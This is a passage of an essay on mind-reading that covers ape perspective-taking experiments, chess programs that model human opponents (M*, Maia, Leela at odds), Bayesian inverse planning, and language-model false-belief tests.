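The possibility of such a rule complicates nearly all of these experiments. A mind-reading subordinate infers from a clear line between the dominant's eyes and the fruit that the dominant sees the fruit, and therefore that it will take it. A behaviour-reading subordinate predicts the taking directly from the clear line. Both animals hold back when the line is clear and go ahead when a barrier blocks it.

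Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk pressed this objection, which the philosopher Robert Lurz calls the logical problem. Ordinary controls can't remove it because an ape can't observe another animal's seeing directly. A mind-reader has to infer it from something visible, such as the direction of a head or an open door. If experimenters remove that cue, the mind-reader can't make the inference, and if they keep it, the behaviour-reader can use it too. The objection also applies to false beliefs. An ape could pass the King Kong test by expecting people to search for things where they last saw or faced them, and Krupenye and colleagues accept that such a rule could explain their result.

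Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, replied that these explanations look ad hoc, because critics supply a different rule for each experiment and there is rarely evidence that the animals have had the experiences needed to learn it. The complaint is reasonable, especially about the first trials of a new task. It is weaker against a critic who thinks the rule is innate, or who has a single rule that covers many experiments.

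A defender can also argue that mind-reading is the simpler explanation. Chimpanzees respond to heads, barriers and open doors, both when they follow another's gaze and when they compete for food. They may combine these cues into one internal state that guides all their behavior toward the other animal, instead of using a separate rule for each cue and response. If that state plays the same role that the thought "he sees it" plays in a human, it is natural to say that it represents seeing. Lurz replies that it might represent only the clear line between eyes and object, which is a physical relation. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, since an animal that can use this relation flexibly is already much cleverer than one that has merely learned to fear a turned head.

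### A barrier that only looks opaque

Heyes proposed a way to separate the two explanations. An animal first wears an unfamiliar pair of goggles and learns whether it can see through them, then sees someone else wearing them. See-through and opaque goggles might look the same to a viewer who has never worn them. If the animal still treats the wearer differently depending on its own earlier experience, it can't be relying only on how the wearer looks or behaves.

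Eighteen-month-old infants pass a version of this test with blindfolds. Chimpanzees have had mixed results. They begged no more from a person in a see-through mask than from a person in an opaque one. But when they competed for food in *The goggles experiment*, by Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, they preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew was opaque rather than one that looked the same but that they had seen through before.

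Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with the King Kong films. They showed 24 apes a cloth barrier that was see-through at close range, and another 23 apes an opaque one that looked identical from a distance. An experimenter moved food and other objects behind the barrier for about five minutes so that each ape could learn whether it was see-through. All the apes then watched the same film. A man sees Kong hide an object in one of two boxes. The man then hurries behind the barrier. Kong moves the object to the other box, takes it out again and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches towards the space between the boxes.

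Apes that knew the barrier as opaque should expect the man to try the first box, while the others should expect him to know that the object has gone. The apes' looking times fitted this prediction. Those in the opaque group looked longer at the first box than at the other, those in the see-through group showed no preference, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). Since all the apes watched the same film, a rule about the man's visible behaviour would not predict this difference.

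The evidence is fragile, though. Only 30 of the 47 apes contributed to the comparison, 13 of them in the opaque group. First looks, the measure used in 2016, did not differ between the groups. In the opaque group, which largely repeated one version of the earlier experiment, seven apes looked first at the correct box and six at the other. More recent studies of this kind have relied mainly on looking time, which seems to give more consistent results, but the lack of an effect on the original measure is still awkward. The researchers also changed the design partway through, after one chimpanzee was afraid of a black version of the barrier, and analysed only the trials with white barriers.

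Heyes proposed this test, so she can hardly object to it in principle. Lurz and some other sceptics think that even a clear pass would not be enough to show mind-reading. They argue that the ape may learn from its own experience that the mesh leaves a clear line to whatever is behind it and that the opaque cloth doesn't. It can then apply a behaviour rule it already has, that people act on events to which they had a clear line. The ape has used its experience to learn about the cloth, and only the rule concerns the man. This reply is coherent, but it makes the behaviour-reader more like a mind-reader, because the ape now has to use what it could once see for itself to recognise a clear line that it cannot see from where it sits.

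### A simulated chimpanzee

Researchers can find out how little a task requires by building something simple that can do it. A group in Tartu and Berlin did this with the food competition. Aru and Vicente (2018) thought it suitable because the animal has one clear goal, to get the food (*What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*). *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the work.

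The simulated subordinate shares a grid with one piece of food and a dominant that never learns. A small neural network controls the subordinate's moves. The subordinate loses 1,000 points if it eats food within the dominant's field of view, gains 1,000 if it eats food outside it, and loses a tenth of a point with each step. It moves at random at first, and over 20 million steps, training gradually adjusts the network's connections to raise the score.

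The network receives grids of ones and zeros that show where the food and the animals are and which squares the subordinate can currently see. It also receives the direction the dominant is facing, as one of four options. The programmers have therefore done much of the work of perception, and the network doesn't have to recognise a chimpanzee in an image. To determine whether the dominant can see the food, it has to combine the dominant's position, the direction the dominant faces and the position of the food. It also has a short-term memory, because the dominant and the food can drop out of the subordinate's view as the subordinate moves.

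Labash and colleagues compared two ways of giving it this information. In the bird's-eye version, the grid is a fixed map with north at the top, but squares the subordinate can't see are left blank. In the egocentric version, the grid is centred on the subordinate and rotates when the subordinate turns. The dominant's direction is then given relative to the subordinate, as facing towards it, facing the same way, or facing to its left or right.

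Whether a bird's-eye or an egocentric view worked better depended on the task. When the network only had to determine whether the dominant could see the food, it learned much more easily from a bird's-eye map. It reached over 90% accuracy after four passes through the training examples, while the egocentric network had reached only about 83% after twenty. This makes sense because the answer doesn't depend on where the subordinate is. But when the network had to walk to the food, the only agents that did well had egocentric vision and egocentric moves, such as "forward" and "left". They took 93% of the food that was safe to eat and avoided 99% of the food that wasn't. If food is straight ahead, such an agent only has to go forward, whereas an agent with a map must also work out which way it is facing. For agents with bird's-eye vision and compass moves, the paper gives two incompatible figures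 for safe food taken, 78% and 33%, but both are lower than 93%.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, and in three of the four kinds of agent it could reliably detect whether the dominant saw the food. This doesn't establish that the networks represented what the dominant saw, because there were no barriers in this world and the dominant's field of view was everything in front of it. If we replaced the dominant with a lamp that lit half the grid, and took away points for eating in the light, the network would have the same task and need the same internal signal, but we wouldn't say it was attributing sight to the lamp.

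So choosing food according to what a rival can see does not, on its own, show that the chooser has any idea of seeing. This supports the behaviour-reading side, but it doesn't show that apes choose in the same way as the network. The network practised one task for thousands of episodes, while the chimpanzees had no training on theirs and also had to deal with barriers and remember which rival had been watching. Labash and colleagues recognise this difference and call their agents' ability "level 0", below the Level 1 of apes and children. An ape's success in an unfamiliar situation, as when the experimenters swap the dominants or bring in the tinselled barrier, is therefore better evidence of mind-reading than any number of correct choices in a familiar one.

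### Whether any of it is felt

In these experiments, "see" has had a quite limited meaning. An ape that knows its rival has seen the fruit knows, roughly, that the rival has information about where the fruit is and will act on it. This is close to Block's access-consciousness, but it doesn't include the idea that the fruit looks like anything to the rival. Hare and colleagues thought their chimpanzees might remember what the dominant had been able to see and then act as if the dominant were still looking. In their view, this did not require the subordinate to imagine how things would look from the dominant's place.

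The results also don't show whether an ape feels anything while it works out what another knows. Apes very probably have felt experience, but every ape in these studies was awake and watching, so the experimenters did not compare conscious with unconscious tracking of a rival's knowledge. They measured where the animals went, where they looked and when they pointed. An ape that used the same information in the same way, but without any experience of doing so, would produce the same measurements.

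To pass the goggles test, the ape has to draw on its own experience of looking through the cloth, but all it needs from that experience is the fact that one can see through the cloth. If the ape remembers what looking through it was like and imagines the man in its place, felt experience may well be part of how it arrives at the answer. But a robot could discover the same fact by pointing its camera at the cloth, and could then use it to predict what another robot behind the cloth would do.

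## Predicting an opponent's reply: what chess programs model

Chess removes one difficulty that the apes faced, because both players can see where all the pieces are. But a player may not notice what a piece threatens, and so may believe that a losing move is safe. Someone who can tell what an opponent will overlook can set a trap.

People who play against a chess computer usually take the intentional stance towards it. Whether the computer does anything similar in return depends on the program. For a long time, even the strongest programs hardly modelled their opponents.

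### Minimax on a small tree

Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and scores are measured in pawns, with positive scores favoring the program. After A, the score is +1 whatever the opponent replies. After B, the opponent has one good reply, the refutation, which makes the score −2. Any other reply loses her queen and makes the score +9.

Most programs have chosen between such moves with minimax, a rule that Claude Shannon applied to chess in 1950. The program works backwards from the ends of the tree, taking the lowest available score where the opponent is to move and the highest where the program is to move. That makes A worth +1 and B worth −2, so the program plays A.

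A chess game has too many possible continuations to search to the end, so the program stops some moves ahead and estimates the value of the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that might count the pieces and check the safety of the kings. It uses the same function for both sides. This amounts to assuming that the opponent evaluates positions exactly as the program does and will choose the move it would choose in her place.

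This is often untrue of human opponents. If the opponent finds the refutation with probability p, the average score for move B is

−2p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 11p.

Move B's expected value is higher than move A's value of 1 whenever p, the probability that the opponent finds the refutation, is below 8/11, or about 73%. B is worth −0.9 against a grandmaster who finds the refutation nine times in ten, so A is the better move, but B is worth +3.5 against a club player who finds it half the time. To choose well, the program needs an estimate of p, which depends on the opponent as well as the board.

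Minimax has the advantage of working without this estimate. *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) explains that, with a perfect evaluation function, minimax guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. It does not guarantee the most that one could win from a weak opponent. The paper gives an example from the checkers program Chinook, which had proved that a certain line was a draw when people thought the program was winning. Chinook then made a move that led to an obvious draw, which looked like a bug. The program treated all draws as equal, so it had no way to prefer the drawn positions in which a human was more likely to go wrong.

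### A player inside a player

In *The M\* Algorithm* (1994), Carmel and Markovitch tried to build a model of the opponent into the search. They pointed out that human players adjust to their opponents, while a minimax program plays the same way against a novice as against an expert. They defined a player as a strategy, made up of an evaluation function and a search depth, together with a model of the opponent. That model is itself a player, so it has its own strategy and opponent model. This inner model describes the program as the opponent sees it.

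The M* algorithm uses a model of the opponent's evaluation function and search depth wherever she is to move. It predicts her reply by searching with her function and depth, then scores that reply with the program's own function. Suppose the program is considering move B, which the opponent can refute with a line that starts with a rook sacrifice. Another reply wins a pawn at once but loses her queen three moves later. If the model describes someone who looks only one move ahead, the simulated opponent takes the pawn, so M* scores move B at +9 and plays it.

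The inner model matters when the opponent looks further ahead. Suppose the program searches six moves deep, but the opponent believes it searches only two. She may leave a rook where a four-move combination would win it, because she expects the program to miss the combination. M* can predict this because it represents her beliefs about the program separately from how the program actually plays. This is a formal version of meta-perception, and it resembles the thief's reasoning that the guard expects him to run.

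Ordinary minimax also has nested replies, since the program predicts the opponent's move by calculating how it would itself respond. But every layer runs the same search with a little less depth left, and none of them represents this particular opponent or what she thinks of the program.

M* takes longer than minimax programs, which save time by using alpha-beta pruning to skip replies that can't change the choice of move. Once a minimax program has calculated that A is worth +1 and has found a reply to B worth −2, it can stop looking at B, because the opponent will choose that reply or something even worse for the program. M* has to keep searching because the modelled opponent might not choose that reply, and the program has to work out which one she would choose. According to Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, pruning is impossible in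 the general case, although they proved a condition under which the program can still skip some branches.

Sturtevant and Bowling concluded that in two-player games the gain from such models did not make up for the lost search depth. A later algorithm, PrOM, brought no large improvement either, even with a perfect model of the opponent from the start. This makes sense for chess between strong players. If the opponent nearly always finds the refutation, a program gains little by estimating p and a lot by looking one move further. Opponent modelling was at most a minor part of Deep Blue.

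A wrong model can also do harm. If the opponent in the example looks further ahead than the model assumes, M* plays into the refutation that minimax would have avoided. Carmel and Markovitch demonstrated this danger in experiments and designed a more cautious version for cases where a limit on the model's error is known. They also had a program learn an opponent's search depth and evaluation function from that opponent's past moves. The program needed only a few examples to agree with the opponent almost perfectly, provided it had access to all the features the opponent's function used. But the opponent was also a program, with a fixed strategy, and people play less consistently.

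Models of the opponent are more useful in games with more than two players. Sturtevant and Bowling tested this with three-player Spades, a card game in which players bid how many tricks they will win, with all the cards visible to the programs. Some programs played to win as many tricks as possible. Others played more cautiously to avoid exceeding their bids, since surplus tricks eventually lead to a points penalty. When both kinds had correct models of each other, the cautious programs won 74.7% of the games. This fell to 53.5% when the cautious programs wrongly modeled the others as cautious too.

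The cautious programs' win rate also fell, to 59.0%, when they modelled their opponents correctly but their opponents modelled them incorrectly. Their search assumed that the opponents had an accurate model of them, so it predicted the wrong replies. In this game, an error about how opponents model the program lowers its win rate somewhat less than an error about the opponents themselves, but the drop is still large.

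### Learning where people go wrong

M* describes an opponent by an evaluation function and a depth of search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether human players can be described in a similar way. It used fifteen versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, each with a different limit on how far it looks ahead. All fifteen predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the strongest versions predicted best for players of almost every level. A weakened Stockfish makes different mistakes from those weak human players make.

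McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead trained neural networks on human games from the website Lichess to predict what move a person at a given skill level will play, rather than what move should be played. Their system, Maia, consists of nine networks. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one band of 100 rating points, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999; the average Lichess rating at the time was 1525. A network receives a position and gives a probability for each move, and training raises the probability of the move the person made. Maia does no search, so it doesn't work out what would follow from a move.

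Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports tests on about half a million positions in each rating band. The networks predicted the exact move between 46% and just over 52% of the time, compared with 35–40% for weakened versions of Stockfish. Each network was most accurate for players near its own band. Even when a player made a terrible mistake, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicted that exact move about a quarter of the time, which would not have been possible if weak players' blunders were random. In one position, the networks for players rated 1100 to 1400 predicted a tempting pawn push that attacks the queen but throws away most of White's advantage, while the networks for stronger players predicted the correct capture.

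Later versions of Maia handle all the ratings in one network. The latest, Maia-3, also receives the previous positions in the game and both players' ratings, so its prediction can depend on the opponent's rating. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) compares Maia-3 with earlier systems on 884,049 positions. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0%, a rival system called Allie 55.9% and Maia-3 57.1%. GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted 53.7%, more than Maia-2, but it had access to the earlier moves and Maia-2 did not.

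No system could reach 100% accuracy, because the same person may play different moves in the same position on different days. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy as a measure partly because it ignores this variation. The criticism also applies to the small tree, where a program needs to estimate p, the probability of the refutation, to choose between A and B. A network that always predicts the most popular reply could score well on accuracy and still estimate p poorly.

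Maia predicts the moves of players at a certain level. The researchers could also train it further on one person's games, and Maia Chess reported up to 65% accuracy for particular players. According to *Matilda* (2026), this method improves accuracy by four or five percentage points but needs at least 5,000 of the person's games, and with 1,000 it often does worse than the ordinary Maia. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a newer method that starts from players whose games resemble the new player's and needs only about 20 games. This is closer to what a human does after studying an opponent's habits.

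A person who predicts a beginner's blunder usually sees the threat the beginner will miss. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar inside Maia-2. They used more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when it imitates a weak player and the best move when it imitates a strong one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating Maia-2 was imitating. So the network still represents the threat when it predicts that a weak player will miss it.

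Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a move. For the weakest players, the network now chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. The network evidently still had the information needed for the best move, which is part of what passing a false-belief test requires. But the experiment does not show that any state inside Maia-2 represents the weak player's *failure to see* the threat. The low rating may just reduce the threat's effect on the predicted move.

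### Playing without a knight

Maia only imitates people. A program that beats people by exploiting their mistakes has to combine a model of those mistakes with strong play. The best examples are programs that give odds, meaning they start the game without one or more of their pieces.

A minimax program is badly suited to playing without a knight. Because it calculates against perfect replies, every line looks lost, and it has little basis for choosing a complicated position over a simple one. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, has a setting called contempt that helps. Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* explains how contempt adjusts these estimates for an assumed difference in rating between the players. For games that Leela starts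 without a knight, the developers suggested an advantage of 250 rating points. The setting raises Leela's evaluation of positions in which the stronger player should eventually win, but it doesn't predict any particular mistake.

Contempt worked less well when Leela gave up more material. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network sometimes played as if its missing bishops were still on the board. The developers then trained a special network for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024) says in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the training games were between the old version with contempt and a program that emulated strong human play. The network could learn from them which positions are difficult for such an opponent, whether or not those positions are objectively good.

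In 2024 the new version played an unofficial 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It started each game without a knight, and each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The older version had lost a knight-odds match to David Navara in March of that year, with two wins, two draws and six losses. In December, the new version beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to the special network. That seems likely, though two short matches against different people are not a controlled comparison.

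Leela's results at knight odds depend heavily on how much time the human has. In January 2025, Leela gave knight odds to Joel Benjamin in a classical match, with an hour per player plus 30 seconds a move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the odds project, as reporting two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. But in the same discussion Kaufman reported that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, had lost 8.5 to 0.5 at knight odds in nine fast games. In the small tree, more time raises p, and Leela's traps are no longer worth setting.

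Strong players kept losing fast games at larger odds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of 30 fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14, after several other grandmasters had failed.

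VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report on the Benjamin match, describes a moment late in the match when Leela could have forced a draw but chose a weaker move to keep playing for a win. Leela was behind in the match, and the reporter thought it seemed to realise it had to win. But the program could have chosen this move without any information about the match score, because a network trained to expect human mistakes may rate its chances in a bad position above a guaranteed draw.

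### Freezing the opponent's thoughts

One improvement to Leela makes its model of the opponent easier to see. Leela normally searches possible continuations repeatedly, visiting those that look good for whoever is to move more often, and averages the scores of the positions it reaches. Joshi (2025) noticed in *Search-contempt* that when Leela starts with a material handicap, it plays worse if it searches for too long. Without its queen, against a fixed opponent, it won 23% of games when it searched 100 positions per move, 35% with 800, and only 25% with 20,000.

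The small tree shows why. Early in the search, Leela divides its visits to move B among several replies. As the search identifies the refutation as the best reply, Leela visits it more and more, so the average for B sinks towards −2. Leela therefore rejects the trap, even though the opponent would probably have missed the refutation.

Joshi let Leela search its own moves without limit but stopped it from improving the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. After that, Leela samples the replies in the proportions they had reached by then. If the first five visits to move B included the refutation twice, Leela keeps p at 0.4, and B is worth 9 − 4.4, or +4.6. With this change, Leela won 82% of its queen-odds games at 20,000 positions per move. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

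Leela predicts the opponent's reply by running its own search from the opponent's side of the board and stopping early. This is simulation in the sense Premack and Woodruff considered for Sarah. The method assumes that a human overlooks roughly what Leela overlooks in the first few visits of its search. The results with weakened versions of Stockfish give some reason to doubt this, but a trap can work without an exact prediction, as long as people often miss moves that take a long search to find.

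### Does the program understand its opponent?

When Leela gives odds, it picks moves that a perfect opponent would refute, because a human probably won't. If a grandmaster did this, we would say that she understood what her opponent was likely to miss. That is much of what perspective-taking is for, and we wouldn't think less of her understanding because she had acquired it by studying thousands of games. Hardly anyone believes that Leela feels anything, so on this interpretation at least one part of mind-reading works without felt experience.

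Whether a chess program understands its opponent depends on how it arrives at its moves. A sceptic will say that the program only estimates the probabilities of moves and has no idea that anyone is there. If we replaced the grandmaster with a device that picked its replies at random, with the same probabilities as hers, Leela ought to play the same moves. But so should a human who only cares about winning, and we don't conclude from this that humans never understand their opponents.

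The programs differ in how they model an opponent. Contempt is a single number for the difference in strength. The special odds network may contain no separate model of the opponent. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the program's games, says that the network trained against Maia networks but doesn't consult them while it plays. If so, it resembles Dennett's bird that feigns a broken wing, since training could have given Leela its traps without giving it any representation of what its opponents believe.

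Of these programs, M* most plausibly attributes something like a belief to its opponent. It computes what the opponent thinks a position is worth, keeps this separate from its own evaluation, and uses it to predict her move. It also models her view of the program. Yet M* brought little benefit in practice, while Maia predicts people's moves far better than a weakened engine does, without explicitly representing their beliefs. Accurate prediction is therefore a poor guide to whether a program attributes mental states. The "no" for the chess program under mind-reading in the earlier table is reasonable for an ordinary minimax program but much more debatable for M*.

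Perhaps Maia has learned an internal state that represents what the player notices. Researchers could test this by looking for activity in the network that marks a threat as one the player will miss, and then changing it. If Maia's predictions then changed in the way a person's play would change on noticing the threat, and did so in many kinds of positions, that would be some evidence for such a state. The experiments by Jiao and colleagues instead changed how the network used its own information about threats.

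Even then, the state would only be used to predict moves. If the thief knows that the guard thinks the torch is still on the crate, he can predict where the guard will look, what he will tell a colleague and whether he will be surprised. Because one belief explains all these things, it makes sense to distinguish the belief from the behaviour. But an opponent in Maia's world can only move a piece. It is hard to say how representing that she believes a move is safe would differ from representing that she is likely to play it.

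An incident at a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 shows how little a chess program models. The players sat at real boards and entered their moves into a computer, and one entered the wrong move just as he was about to force a draw. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the organisers gave him the draw. They understood that he hadn't meant to play the move on the screen. Leela received only the move and had no way to represent an intention that differed from it.

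We could test this limit by showing an opponent a faulty display with one knight on the wrong square. A person who knew about the fault would work out what position the opponent saw and predict her move from that. Maia takes only one board as input. A programmer could give M* a separate board for the opponent's view, but then the programmer would have done the perspective-taking.

Leela also has no information about its individual opponent. In Jerusalem, where it played every game without a rook or at similar odds, it did better against the stronger players than one would expect. According to Leela Chess Zero, the program plays as if every opponent were good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose. A human master would soon notice that her opponent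 was a twelve-year-old and avoid the draw.

The complaint about chess programs is that they leave out too much of what a mind is like, and one could meet it by building a program that models more of it. This complaint doesn't depend on John Searle's general argument that following rules for symbols never amounts to understanding, which would apply to any program, including one that coped with faulty displays and nervous children.

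The objection that the program has nothing at stake is harder to assess. A spectator with nothing at stake may still see a blunder coming, so stakes can't be necessary for prediction. But understanding an opponent includes understanding what is at stake for them. Xiong had a losing score against Leela on his first day and still went on to win the prize. A friend might have guessed from his character that he would come back, or that a bad day would make him more careful. Nothing in Leela's model represented wanting to win, so it could model only his replies.

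## Inferring beliefs from behaviour and words: Bayesian models and language models

Outside chess, an observer usually has to work out someone's desires and beliefs at the same time. If Sally opens the kitchen cupboard, she may want the chocolate and think it's in there, or she may know it's in the drawer and want a biscuit.

One account of how people do this treats it as a calculation with probabilities. The observer has a rough theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and runs the theory backwards, from an action to the mental states that probably produced it. Psychologists call this Bayesian inverse planning, because it uses Bayes' rule:

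P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of the mental state after the observer has seen the action. It is proportional (∝) to the probability that someone in that mental state would act this way, multiplied by the prior, the probability the observer gave that mental state before seeing the action.

### Sally opens the cupboard

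Suppose we give a probability of 0.8 to Sally's thinking that the chocolate is in the drawer and 0.2 to her thinking that it's in the cupboard. She wants the chocolate, and with probability 0.9 she opens the place where she thinks it is. Otherwise she absent-mindedly opens the other one. We then see her open the cupboard. The probability that she thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard and opens it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that she thinks it's in the drawer but opens the cupboard by mistake is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The posterior probability that she thinks it's in the cupboard is therefore 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

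One action has raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.69. We still aren't certain, because we started out fairly confident of the drawer and Sally sometimes makes mistakes.

The calculation changes if we don't know what she wants. Suppose she knows the biscuits are in the cupboard, and there is a 0.3 chance that she wants one, whatever she believes about the chocolate.

| She wants | She thinks the chocolate is in the | Prior | Chance that she opens the cupboard | Product |
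|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Drawer | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Chocolate | Cupboard | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| Biscuit | Drawer | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Biscuit | Cupboard | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 |

The products now add up to 0.452, and the two "cupboard" rows make up 0.18 of that. So the probability that Sally thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard is only about 0.40, although her action is the same. Wanting a biscuit would explain the action just as well, and the probability that she wants one has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6. In *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), every term in the formula also depends on the environment. If the drawer is stuck, for example, we learn very little from seeing her open the cupboard.

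### The missing food truck

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people's judgements follow this kind of calculation. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, which serve Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has only two parking spots for the trucks. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.

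People who watched an animation of this, with a triangle as the student, judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The truck was not on campus that day, so they had attributed to him a desire for something that wasn't there and a false belief about where it was.

To get from the student's path to these judgements, the model assumes that he sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally on what he sees, and then plans an efficient route to the food he wants, with a small penalty for each step. It also allows for occasional poor choices, like Sally's slips. For each combination of desires and initial beliefs, the model calculates how likely the path would be and multiplies that likelihood by the prior, as in the table.

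In the first experiment, sixteen people rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Baker and colleagues also tried simpler models. One assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are, and its correlation with the belief ratings was about zero. Another ignored the effort of walking and correlated with them only slightly better, at 0.10.

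A third rival resembles behaviour-reading, because it predicted the ratings directly from whether the student moved towards each spot, without any model of his mind. It did as well as the Bayesian model on beliefs, at 0.77, though its predictions mostly fell into two clumps. It did much worse on desires, at 0.62. In the second experiment, the viewers couldn't see where the food carts were and had to work it out from the path of someone whose preferences they knew. The Bayesian model reached 0.91 and the motion rule 0.61, even though the researchers had fitted 48 separate weights for the motion rule. So cues from movement may be enough to predict some judgements about beliefs, but they did so poorly when the viewers had to reason from what someone had evidently seen.

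These figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy about anyone's mind, since the triangle has no real beliefs or desires. Baker and colleagues make a claim about which judgements people reach, not that people go through every combination of beliefs and desires as their program does. People might use some shortcut. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, found that the judgements themselves differ when there are many ways to reach a goal. Perfect inverse planning then departs from human judgement, and they got a better fit by adding a bias towards plans that are easy to predict.

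A deeper problem is where the possibilities in the table come from. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill point out in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (2026) that any finite set of observations fits indefinitely many beliefs. A boy who looks for his chocolate in the blue cupboard may think that it's there every day except Thursdays. Nothing he has done rules this out, though we don't consider it. We also have to decide which of his actions are slips, because people are only partly rational. Apperly and colleagues conclude that people fill these gaps with background assumptions they have learned from others, and that good mind-reading is partly a matter of attributing what other people would find plausible.

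This seems right about the table. I could have listed a third thing for Sally to want, or a third place for the chocolate, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which rows to include.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh hypotheses, but someone has to list them first. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that does some of this listing automatically, by proposing a Bayesian model for each question and adjusting it as needed. This leaves less work for the programmer, but the system still needs a source of plausible assumptions for its proposals.

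### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Human writing is full of such assumptions, and language models are neural networks that learn from it to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody programs them with a theory of belief, so researchers were surprised when the models began to pass written versions of the false-belief tests that psychologists give to children.

Michal Kosinski tested eleven language models on stories, including one kind in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty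 new tasks.

Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe it held chocolate. Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched or beat people on several kinds of test, including false beliefs and indirect requests, though many of the items had probably been in its training data. They also found that people do worse on altered stories like Ullman's, but still do better than the models.

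Pi and colleagues traced many of the models' errors to missing knowledge about the world. When they spelled out that Sam can see what is inside a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared. This partly defends the models, since one can understand beliefs without knowing what "transparent" implies. But connecting a see-through material with what someone can see is also part of tracking what others see, and apes had to make the same connection to pass the goggles test.

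### Saying what someone believes and acting on it

All these tests consist of questions about a finished story. A thief who can say that the guard thinks the torch is still on the crate, but can't use this to plan his way out, has a limited grasp of the guard's mind. Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, answering such questions correctly, from functional theory of mind, using the answers to choose what to do. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the difference the literal–functional gap. Hu and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track characters' beliefs but had trouble using them to choose actions.

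Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, measured the gap by reversing the false-belief test. They gave a model a goal, such as making one character believe that an object is in a room where it isn't. The model couldn't talk to the characters and could only send them in and out of rooms and move or alter objects. For example, it could let a character see the object, send her away and then move it. Some goals concerned what one character believes about another's belief, and some combined two or three such aims.

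Six models each attempted 600 tasks, and forty people who had passed two easy qualifying tasks attempted fifteen each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the people, though its success varied more with the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. The people did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not significantly. The comparison is a little uneven because the people used a click-and-drag display and the models used text. Both people and models found it harder to produce false beliefs than true ones.

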